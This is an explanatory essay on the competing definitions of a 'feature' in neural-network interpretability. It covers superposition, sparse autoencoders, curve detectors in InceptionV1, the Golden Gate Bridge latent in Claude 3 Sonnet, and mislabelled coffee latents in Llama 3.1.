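# What counts as a feature of a neural network: the competing definitions

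## The candidate definitions and how to test them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output using long lists of numbers. Its developers design the training procedure, but that procedure sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does, so building a network doesn't tell them how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out. Its researchers mostly describe networks as made up of features, such as a feature for curves in one network and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in another, but they have no agreed definition of "feature". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions and write that satisfying formal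 definitions "are elusive".

### A layer with two neurons

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. Suppose that a layer in an image network produces only two numbers, and that a photograph of a cat gives (5, 0), one of a lawn gives (0, 5), and one of a car gives (3, 4). Each vector can be drawn on graph paper as an arrow from the origin. A fainter car might give (1.5, 2), an arrow half as long in the same direction. Most directions in the space of activation vectors mix several of the numbers.

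Many layers apply a simple function to each number separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. This makes the individual coordinates special, and researchers call each coordinate of such a layer a neuron. Elsewhere in a network, the individual coordinates aren't special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. If one applied a linear transformation to the embeddings and undid it in the next set of weights, the model would behave identically, but the coordinates would be completely different. So there is no point in asking what the seventeenth number in an embedding means, though it may still make sense to ask about a direction.

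The first neuron of the invented layer reads 5 for the cat and 3 for the car. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) illustrates the term with the same pair. One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. The invented layer fits three properties into two numbers, but its directions are not all close to perpendicular, since the car direction lies only 37 degrees from the lawn direction. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition causes interference, so a measurement along the cat direction gives 3 for the car photograph, which contains no cat. A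 network can tolerate or filter out this noise if few of the properties are present at once. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

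Superposition is defined in terms of features, so how many features a layer holds in superposition depends on what counts as a feature. Disagreeing about the definition of "feature" therefore means disagreeing about superposition too.

Almost every study also uses interventions, in which researchers change an internal state of the network, let the rest of the computation run, and observe the output. For example, they might replace (5, 0) with (3, 4) while the network processes the cat photograph and see whether the answer changes to "car". *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which applies the theory of causal inference to interpretability, explains what interventions add to observation, using the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If the activation vectors in one layer differ between requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, a researcher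 can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. But an earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the vectors and the refusals. If overwriting the vectors changes how often the model refuses, then changes at that layer do affect refusal, at least under the conditions of the test. This result doesn't establish that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of request.

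### Sparse autoencoders

Someone who has only the vector (3, 4) cannot tell what was in the photograph. It could be a car at strength 5, or a cat at strength 3 on a lawn at strength 4, since the two sums come out the same. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the field's most popular instrument for choosing between such readings. It is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activation vectors, without labels, to approximate each vector x as

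x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a bias, one fixed vector that enters every sum. The d's are directions, the same for all inputs, and the f's are strengths, zero or positive, which depend on the input. A latent is one entry in this list, a direction together with its strength on each input. The list is usually much longer than the activation vector. One part of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths from x, and the decoder adds up the directions. Writing x̂ for the rebuilt vector, training makes the following quantity as small as it can:

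|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest penalises the total strength of the active latents, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Other versions penalise or limit the number of active latents instead.

Suppose the SAE has learned the example's three directions, each with length one: cat (1, 0), lawn (0, 1) and car (0.6, 0.8). Both readings of (3, 4) rebuild it exactly, but "car at 5" has a total strength of 5 and "cat at 3, lawn at 4" has a total of 7. The objective favours the car, which is correct for that photograph. A photograph of a cat sitting on a lawn has the vector (5, 5). The true description, "cat at 5, lawn at 5", has a total of 10, but "car at 6.25, cat at 1.25" rebuilds the same vector with a total of 7.5, so the objective favours the wrong description. This happens because the three directions share a plane and two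 of the properties appear together. SAEs rely on the assumption that real layers have more dimensions and that only a few of the things they represent are present at once.

Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers often call an entry of the SAE's list a "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings. Whether a latent counts as a feature depends on the definition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think that it can. It argues that networks trained to classify recover the hidden variables behind their data up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding, which includes SAEs, can then extract those variables. However, the framework's final step scores the extracted features by how well they match concepts that people understand. This assumes a different definition, in which a feature is something people can understand.

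### Vehicle and content

Part of the confusion arises because researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for something in the world, or at least in the input, a double usage that the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) observed in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. Philosophers of mind call the internal state that does the representing the vehicle, and the thing or property it represents the content. On a map, the blue line is a vehicle and the river is its content. In the invented layer, the vehicle is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the content is presumably cars.

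One of his examples comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues propose that features are properties of the input. They illustrate this by saying that curve detectors occur reliably in vision models "and so are a feature", but a curve detector is a neuron that responds to a property of the input, the curve.

The slip is harmless in conversation, but in research it confuses two questions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that asking what a network represents requires different evidence from asking which of its internal states represent it. A researcher may locate a direction correctly but label it "cars" when the network is tracking wheels or tarmac. Philosophers' theories of what makes a label correct are covered in a separate section. A commenter on the 2024 essay thought it was harder to avoid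 confusion about a different ambiguity, which is that some researchers find features by their local statistics and others by their effect on the whole computation. The SAE objective above uses local statistics, since it doesn't refer to the network's output.

### The definitions on offer

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions in 2022. The first is that a feature is any function of the input. They objected that this is too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. The second is that a feature is a property that people understand, but this would exclude a chemical structure unknown to chemists but discovered by AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. The third is that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote the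 paper with this definition in mind, though they called it "slightly circular" and said they "aren't overly attached to it".

The disagreement persists four years later. Joshi and colleagues list four current uses of the word in mechanistic interpretability: individual neurons, linear directions, the entries of an SAE's list (which they call the dominant usage) and the components of circuits, the subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour. They think the variety reflects "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". They call any subspace of a layer's representation a feature and treat whether it means anything as a question for experiment. All four uses on their list are vehicles, while all three proposals of 2022 concern contents, so the two lists hardly compete, even though they define the same word. Barez and colleagues try to combine vehicle and content in a single definition.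 They define a feature of a concept as a geometric structure in the space of activation vectors "whose activation is predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of that concept.

Counting more finely, the literature contains at least these candidates:

- whatever property of the input makes a given neuron or other unit respond;
- a concept that people can name;
- a direction in the space of activation vectors;
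- a property to which a larger network would give a neuron of its own;
- a sparse latent variable, of the kind that an SAE looks for;
- a part of the shortest description of the network's activations;
- a pattern in the data that helps to predict the right answer, visible to people or not;
- a variable that the network itself keeps track of;
- a unit of the network's computation, on which later steps act as one piece.

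The definitions give different counts even for the invented layer. If a feature is what a neuron responds to, the layer has two, "cat or car" and "lawn or car". If a feature is something that a network with neurons to spare would separate, there are presumably three: cats, lawns and cars. If any direction counts as a feature, there are infinitely many. And if a feature is a unit of computation, and the next layer only adds the two neurons together, there is just one, the sum. Nothing later in the network can then distinguish the cat from the lawn, because both give 5.

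### Three questions

One test of a definition is whether it is operational, meaning that it comes with a procedure for deciding whether a given candidate is a feature. Two laboratories that follow the procedure on the same network should reach the same verdict. Joshi and colleagues complain that without this kind of precision, the same word refers to different quantities in different papers, and nobody can compare the results. A definition can pass this test and still be arbitrary, as "a feature is any even-numbered neuron" would be.

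Another test is whether the definition is circular, so that only someone who already knows which things are features could apply it. For example, defining a weed as any plant that a competent gardener would pull up works well enough if there is an independent way to identify competent gardeners, such as a diploma. But if a competent gardener is simply one who pulls up the weeds and leaves the flowers, the definition is useless to anyone who can't already tell a weed from a flower. The phrase "sufficiently large" could make the 2022 proposal about larger networks circular in the same way, unless someone can say how large without mentioning features.

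The remaining question is what the definition predicts. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised it in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The hypothesis is roughly that a network's mechanisms all break down into operations on features. In the discussion below the essay, Smith complained that supporters of the hypothesis had often left it too vague to disprove. He took "feature" there to mean a linear direction with a specific function in the model. Under that definition, a structure that plainly has a function in the network, but that no set of independent directions describes well, would count as evidence against the hypothesis. One could always save the hypothesis by defining "feature" more loosely, which he called "a common move".

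The field may not need a single definition. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the real one, and similarly, one way of dividing a network might be useful for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. Sharkey and colleagues allow that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. Both points seem right, but the three questions still matter. If different definitions are legitimate for different purposes, it is even more important that each comes with a test and that failing it counts against the definition.

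The definition from Barez and colleagues is largely operational for a concept such as refusal. Researchers can collect requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, find a structure whose activation distinguishes them, strengthen or suppress it, and see whether refusals become more or less common. The definition sets no threshold for how well the structure must predict refusals or how large the effect must be, so two laboratories could still disagree about borderline cases. It is not circular as long as people can recognise a refusal without looking inside the network. But Barez and colleagues explicitly allow concepts that have no human name. If such a concept can be identified only through the structure that represents it, the definition becomes circular, because the structure is being compared with itself. They also describe features more loosely as representations of "human-interpretable"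 concepts, which avoids the circularity but excludes concepts from undiscovered chemistry, the kind of case that worried Elhage and colleagues.

The definition rules out structures that correlate with a concept but have no effect on behaviour. It allows a concept to have more than one feature. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may be one of several structures that would pass the same test.

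## Curve detectors: a feature as what a unit responds to

The oldest meaning of "feature" in interpretability comes from neuroscience. A neuroscientist records from one cell in an animal's visual system, shows the animal many things, and identifies the property shared by those that make the cell fire. That property is the feature, and the cell is its detector. Researchers can do the same with a single neuron in an artificial network.

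### Frogs and cats

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from single fibres in the optic nerves of frogs. Earlier physiologists had tested the frog's eye with small spots of light and had classified its cells by whether they fired when the spot appeared, when it disappeared, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that this was misleading. They compared it to using flashes of light to learn the code of a man who reports on clouds to a weather station. Instead, they placed the frog's eye in front of a grey metal hemisphere and used magnets to move objects across it, including discs, strips and fly-sized specks. They found four main kinds of fibre:

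- contrast detectors, which fired when a sharp edge entered their part of the visual field and kept firing while it stayed there;
- convexity detectors, which fired for small dark objects with a curved boundary;
- moving-edge detectors, which fired only while an edge was moving;
- dimming detectors, which fired when the light fell over a large area.

The convexity detectors impressed them most. When they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, such a fibre stayed silent. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stayed silent when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The philosophical theories in a later section address whether such a cell represents flies or merely small dark moving things.

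Lettvin and colleagues' rule for naming a fibre amounts to a definition. They looked for the stimulus that caused the most activity, and then for the aspect of it they could keep while varying everything else with little change in the response. The fibre measures how much of that quality a stimulus has. This definition isn't circular, because an electrode can pick out a fibre before anyone knows what the fibre detects. But researchers can only test the stimuli that occur to them. Lettvin and colleagues conceded that nobody could test every possibility, since studying the effect of curvature alone would require every arrangement of three spots, moving in a large variety of ways.

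David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel ran into this problem when they recorded from the visual cortex of cats. They began with light and dark spots, but the cells did not respond. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts how in 1958 they were sliding a black dot into their apparatus when a cell, as Hubel put it, "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the thin shadow cast by the edge of the glass slide, not to the dot.

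Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, reported on 45 cells. One responded strongly to a vertical slit of light, but not at all to a horizontal slit or a large spot. They explained this by mapping the cell's receptive field, the region of the retina in which light affected it. Light on a vertical strip in the middle excited the cell, and light on either side inhibited it. A vertical slit fell only on the exciting strip, but a horizontal slit or a large spot covered both regions, so the effects cancelled.

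In 1972 Horace Barlow, whose earlier frog recordings Lettvin's group had built on, turned such findings into a general theory in his paper *Single Units and Sensation*. He called the pattern that makes a cell fire its trigger feature. He proposed that what an animal perceives at any moment corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for. The response definition requires only that a cell have a preferred stimulus, which is true of any cell that responds at all. Barlow added the substantial claim that single cells are the right things to study to understand perception.

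### Ten neurons in an image network

InceptionV1 is a network from 2014 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Researchers at OpenAI studied it neuron by neuron and published the results in a series of articles called the Circuits thread. Their main example was a group of ten neurons in an early layer, each of which seems to detect curves at a different orientation, although nobody trained the network to find curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports many of the experiments in detail. Both papers present the neurons as a test case for whether networks contain meaningful features beyond simple edge detectors, which some researchers doubted.

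Four of the arguments concern what the neurons respond to. One relies on feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to make a neuron fire more. For the curve neurons, this produced curves every time, even when the researchers added an incentive for varied images. Because the procedure adds only what increases the firing, the result is evidence that curves cause the firing rather than merely accompany it. However, it shows what excites the neuron most, and the neuron could behave differently when it fires weakly.

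Dataset examples are photographs from ImageNet, the collection on which InceptionV1 was trained. Photographs that strongly activate a curve neuron reliably contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain curves that are too flat or slightly tilted. For one neuron, 3b:379, Nick Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. He marked each as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing the wrong way, or unrelated. His labels corresponded well to different ranges of activation.

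Photographs don't come labelled with the radius of a curve, so the researchers also drew synthetic curves. Some of these drawings excited 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The curve neurons tolerated a wide range of radii and largely ignored colour and brightness. The researchers also drew angles to check whether the neurons would respond to any shape with the right orientation. The angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. Tiny changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature sometimes altered the response dramatically, and Cammarata and colleagues describe the neurons as "fragile and non-robust".

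The argument from joint tuning considers the curve neurons as a group. Gradually rotating photographs that excite one neuron makes its response fade and the neuron with the next orientation begin to fire. Together the neurons cover the full circle of orientations, apart from some gaps that other neurons help to fill. This would be a strange coincidence if each detected a different kind of object that happened to have a curved outline.

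### Clocks, faint curves and cups

Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most strongly are of clocks. A clock has a curved rim, so these responses fit a clock detector as well as a curve detector. The same problem arises with any set of stimuli, because some properties will occur together and the responses won't show which of them the unit detects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the series, for example, describes neurons that often fire at the edges of objects, where a finely patterned area meets a smooth one. They also fire at the same change of pattern where there is no object boundary, but responses to object edges alone would make them look like boundary detectors.

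Cammarata and colleagues answer the objection by examining why the neuron fired. Before the layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant. Multiplying each output by its weight therefore gives its exact contribution. The researchers apply feature visualisation to these contributions to get a picture of what the neuron was reacting to in a particular photograph. The pictures show curves, even faint ones in photographs that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. The paper suggests that the neuron was better than people at finding these faint curves.

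This answers the worry about clocks well, but it is less convincing as a way to correct the labels. If researchers decide that a photograph contains a curve because the method shows the neuron responding to one, it becomes hard to count any of the neuron's responses as a mistake.

The response definition doesn't specify whether to count a neuron's firings or weight them by strength, and the choice affects whether 3b:379 looks like a curve detector. The neuron fires in about 11 per cent of cases, mostly very weakly, and only a small fraction of the images that produce weak firing are clear curves. Cammarata and colleagues argue that strong responses matter more because they have more influence on the rest of the network, so they weight each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. Suppose that a neuron fires at strength 1 for ninety images without curves and at strength 100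 for ten images with curves. Only 10 per cent of its firings are for curves, but these contribute 1,000 of a total activation of 1,090, or 92 per cent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the activation of 3b:379. The researchers think the rest could be labelling errors and noise. They may be right, but 45 per cent is a large share to attribute to error and noise.

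In the next layer, a neuron called 4a:406 seemed at first to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. When the researchers looked at the photographs that activated it, they found the tops of cups and pans, seen from an angle. They concluded that "tilted circle detector" described it better, and used it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. Two laboratories could agree about every response of this neuron and still disagree about which feature it detects.

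### How the network builds and uses the detectors

The other three arguments concern the network's weights, which a neuroscientist usually can't inspect. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, and each of the ten neurons combines their outputs over a five-by-five grid of positions. The weights from a simpler detector with a similar orientation are positive along a curve through this grid and small or negative around it. The weights from a detector with the opposite orientation are negative along the curve. So the later neuron fires when many short curves line up to form a longer one. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, although there were many small weights they didn't understand.

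The argument from use is that the next layer uses the curve detectors' outputs to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect if those outputs carry information about curves.

Finally, the researchers set the weights of some artificial neurons by hand, following their account of how the original neurons work. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the two sets on synthetic curves and found that the artificial neurons approximated the original ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is evidence about how the original neurons are built, since it shows that the proposed algorithm can produce roughly the right responses. But a comparison on synthetic curves can't show whether the original neurons also respond to something else.

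Olah and colleagues admit that their seven arguments don't fully rule out that the neurons also respond to a rare second kind of stimulus. But the arguments make it unlikely that the neurons detect something quite different from curves, largely because the evidence from the weights doesn't depend on anyone's choice of photographs. Under the response definition, though, how a unit is built and how later layers use it are only evidence of what it would respond to. A neuron that fired for curves but had no effect on later layers would still have a curve feature. Anyone who thinks such a neuron lacks something important is using a different definition, one based on a feature's role in the network's computation.

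### From cells to directions

*Zoom In* moves towards such a definition. It makes three claims, which Olah and colleagues call speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but regarded this evidence for the last claim as anecdotal.

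The glossary defines a feature as any "scalar function of the input", meaning anything that assigns one number to each input. A "meaningful feature" must also genuinely respond to a property that someone can put into words. This resembles Lettvin's way of naming frog fibres by what they respond to, and *Zoom In* mostly discusses individual neurons. But a direction can combine several neurons, so the responding unit need not be a single cell. The claim that features are fundamental is also about how the network works, whereas Lettvin's naming rule could be applied to any cell.

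The difference matters for cars. One of the later layers of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Someone who recorded from these neurons one at a time would find several dog detectors that also respond to cars. If features are directions, the layer can still have a car feature, made up of small contributions from all of these neurons. Olah and colleagues treat this as a case of superposition, and the earlier car neuron makes it hard to argue that the network mixes cars with dogs because it can't separate them. A later section covers how to define and test such directions.

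### Cat faces and car fronts

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Feature visualisation of the neuron produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny fronts of cars, with nothing obvious in common. This doesn't support the idea that the neuron responds to some subtle quality that all three share, such as a pair of round things that could be eyes or headlights.

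The response definition implies that the neuron detects one disjunctive feature, "cat face or car front or cat leg". This describes the neuron accurately, but it is a poor account of what the layer represents, because later layers can combine this neuron with others to distinguish a cat from a car. Treating the disjunction as one feature also makes the network harder to explain. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately. And if disjunctions of any length are allowed, every neuron that ever fires has exactly one feature, whatever it responds to, so the statement that neurons have features predicts nothing.

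Ruling out disjunctions would exclude too much. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that detects dog heads facing either way. Over several layers, the network processes left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, and then joins the two, so the neuron responds to "left-facing head or right-facing head". Olah and colleagues nevertheless count it as a genuine dog head detector, while they call 4e:55 polysemantic because the things it responds to are unrelated.

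One neuron fires for dog heads facing left or right, and another fires for both cat faces and car fronts. Their responses alone don't show which kinds of image belong together. People naturally group the dog heads because they have the concept of a dog's head, but they have no concept that covers cat faces and car fronts and excludes everything else.

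## The Golden Gate Bridge: a feature as a concept people can name

One way to decide which images belong together is to use people's concepts. On this definition, a feature is a concept that people can name, and a neuron or latent represents the feature if it responds to that concept. Elhage and colleagues began with properties of this kind in mind but settled on a different definition.

### The bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

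The best-known example comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activation vectors from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, and the researchers labelled one of them "Golden Gate Bridge".

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an SAE gives each latent an activation strength at every token. The label came from the text that activated the latent, and the passages that activated it most strongly were essentially all about the bridge. To check the label, the researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations on a scale from 0, where the label is unrelated to the text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies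 the text. The strong activations scored high. Pictures of the bridge also activated the latent, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. The latent also had the highest average activation of any latent on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek.

They also clamped the latent, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value while the model runs. When they clamped it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to a version with the latent turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would suggest spending ten dollars on the toll to drive across the bridge, and it wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

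The label came only from the model's inputs, so the effect on its outputs is a separate test, and the result supported the label. The experiment shows that this direction can bring the bridge into the model's answers. It is weaker evidence about what the latent does in ordinary use, because ten times the maximum is far outside the latent's usual range.

Templeton and colleagues tested the name of another latent by looking for cases that the name didn't fit. The latent fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but it didn't fire when the misspelling appeared in an English sentence, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general detector of typing errors. Because it also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, they concluded that it represents errors in code. Clamping it to a high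 value made the model predict an error message for a correct program, and clamping it to a large negative value made the model predict what a faulty program would have printed without the fault. They suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of error.

### Measuring how well a name fits

If nameability is to be an operational definition, there has to be a procedure for deciding whether a name fits. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, proposed one for image networks. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. A neuron in the networks they studied gives a reading at every position in an image. For each neuron, they kept only the strongest 0.5 per cent of its readings and compared the area these covered with the area marked for each concept:

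overlap score = area covered by both ÷ area covered by either

Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. Suppose a neuron's strongest readings cover 100 pixels in the whole collection, lamps cover 300, and 16 pixels belong to both. The score is those 16 pixels divided by the 384 covered by either, or about 0.042, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector even though 84 per cent of the area it picks out contains no lamp. They found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the order in which networks ranked, which was good enough for their purpose of comparing networks. The choice of threshold is a problem for a definition of "feature", because it decides which neurons represent a feature.

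They also asked people to judge the labels. In the last of the layers they tested, people accepted 71 per cent of the procedure's labels and 91 per cent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The collection had few suitable names for the simple patterns that early layers detect. A neuron that responds to a concept missing from the collection scores badly, however clear the concept is.

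In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether almost every direction in a layer matches some concept, in which case it would mean little that a particular neuron did. They randomly rotated the activation vectors of a layer with 256 neurons, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching coordinate fell by 80 per cent, so directions that match a concept are fairly unusual. However, if the next layer undoes the rotation, the network classifies images exactly as before. The number of coordinates people can name can therefore change without affecting how well the network performs.

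Researchers who use concept activation vectors work the other way round, starting with a name and looking for a direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced these vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To study stripes, a researcher collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups of activation vectors with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The researcher then calculates whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra", and reports the share of zebra pictures for which it would. The classifier will produce a direction for any two sets of pictures, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues compare the result with those from random sets. Because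 the researcher names the concept in advance, the method can't discover one that the researcher didn't think of.

Neither method is practical for labelling millions of latents in a language model, so researchers usually use another language model. The labelling model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Templeton and colleagues did this for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, with Claude 3 Opus as the labelling model, and the latents scored significantly higher on average.

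This procedure is operational, since two laboratories with the same labelling model and the same text should get similar scores. But it tests whether Claude 3 Opus, rather than a person, can name the concept. A low score could mean that the latent matches no concept, or that the labelling model missed the concept.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A name can fail because the latent fires when the concept is absent, or because the latent stays silent when the concept is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from July of that year, define specificity as the likelihood that the concept is present given that the latent fires, and sensitivity as the likelihood that the latent fires given that the concept is present. Suppose that researchers check an invented bridge latent on 10,000 passages, of which 100 are about the bridge:

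| | Latent fires | Latent is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the bridge | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| About something else | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The specificity is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent, and the sensitivity is 40 out of 100, or 40 per cent. (In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, which here would be 9,890 out of 9,900.) Someone who read only the 50 passages on which the latent fires would think "Golden Gate Bridge" was a good label and would not see the 60 passages about the bridge that the latent missed.

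How specific a latent is depends on how strongly it must fire to count as active. The real bridge latent also fired, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that by Anthropic's own ratings the median text on which the latent fires is irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates by eye from the published graph that the label fits less than 10 per cent of the activations, and compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid".

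Templeton and colleagues suggested several possible explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the latent might fire weakly for related ideas. The SAE might have separated the concepts imperfectly, other directions might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong. They also argued that weak activations matter less because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested weighting each activation by its strength, as Cammarata's group had done for the curve detectors. Ignoring weak activations can cause problems, though. The post gives the hypothetical example of shutting down an AI system whenever its "code error" latent fires. Counting every activation would cause many false alarms, but counting only the strongest would miss some real errors.

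Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires text in which someone has found the concept without using the latent. For the July notes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated each from 0 to 10 for its relevance to the bridge and to three other concepts whose latents the May paper had featured: brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The bridge was too rare in the snippets to give a result. For the other three concepts, the researchers took the most relevant snippets and counted a latent as firing if it was active on at least one token.

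Specificity was reasonably good, since the concept was present in most places where the latents fired, though its relevance to the text varied. Sensitivity was poor because each of the three latents failed to fire on most snippets about its concept. For example, the brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing, and the tourist attractions latent did not fire on one about the temple of Angkor Wat.

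Other latents were more sensitive. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet with a rating of at least 9. The latent that fired on the most brain sciences snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, which often have nothing to do with the brain. The researchers also found a latent that fires close to the word "brain", often where the original latent doesn't fire. They suggested that several latents might together cover a broad topic, but they couldn't account for every clear instance of a concept this way.

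These results are preliminary, and Anthropic asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. But they count against the idea that each concept has one latent. If "brain sciences" is a feature because people can name it, then it isn't represented in this model by the latent with that label, or at least not by that latent alone. If the latent does represent a feature, that feature is narrower than the label suggests, and nobody has described it yet.

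### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested whether the findings about Claude hold for a model that outsiders can inspect. They used Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents, which another language model, o4-mini, had labeled.

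One latent behaved much like the bridge latent. Its label was "mentions of coffee and related terms", and it fired on "coffee" and "espresso" in English, German and Japanese, though it missed some rarer terms such as "ristretto". Increasing its strength made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

A different latent, in a later layer, was labeled "references to coffee" but fired on the token "coff", including in the word "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote about a coffin, but when they strongly suppressed the latent, it used words such as "casket". The latent's effects matched the letters it responded to, not its label. A "Morocco" latent also fired on "morsel" and "morals".

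Labels were also poor at distinguishing one latent from another. More than 150 latents across the 32 layers had labels that mentioned coffee, and three of them had exactly the same label but behaved differently. For five coffee latents in one layer, the researchers wrote lists of ten terms to fit each label. The latent with the matching label responded most strongly to the list in only two of the five cases. The test may be slightly unfair, because some latents depend on context that isolated terms don't provide. A latent labelled as responding to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on the word "coffee" on its own but fired after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Its label was wrong, though an accurate one was still possible. A worse error was the label "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", given to a latent that fired on over 96 per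 cent of all tokens.

Steering could also have surprising effects. Slightly strengthening a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase changed it to tennis. Strengthening a latent labelled as referring to pigeons led the model to name the American robin as an example of a bird.

Ronge and colleagues present examples, not a representative sample, so their study doesn't show what share of labels are wrong. It does show that a reader can't tell from the label alone whether a latent responds to coffee or to four letters. They also argue that latents for tokens undermine the project, since the aim was to find human concepts. This seems too strong as an objection to nameability, because the latent's feature has a clear name, "the letters c-o-f-f", and the labelling model gave it the wrong one.

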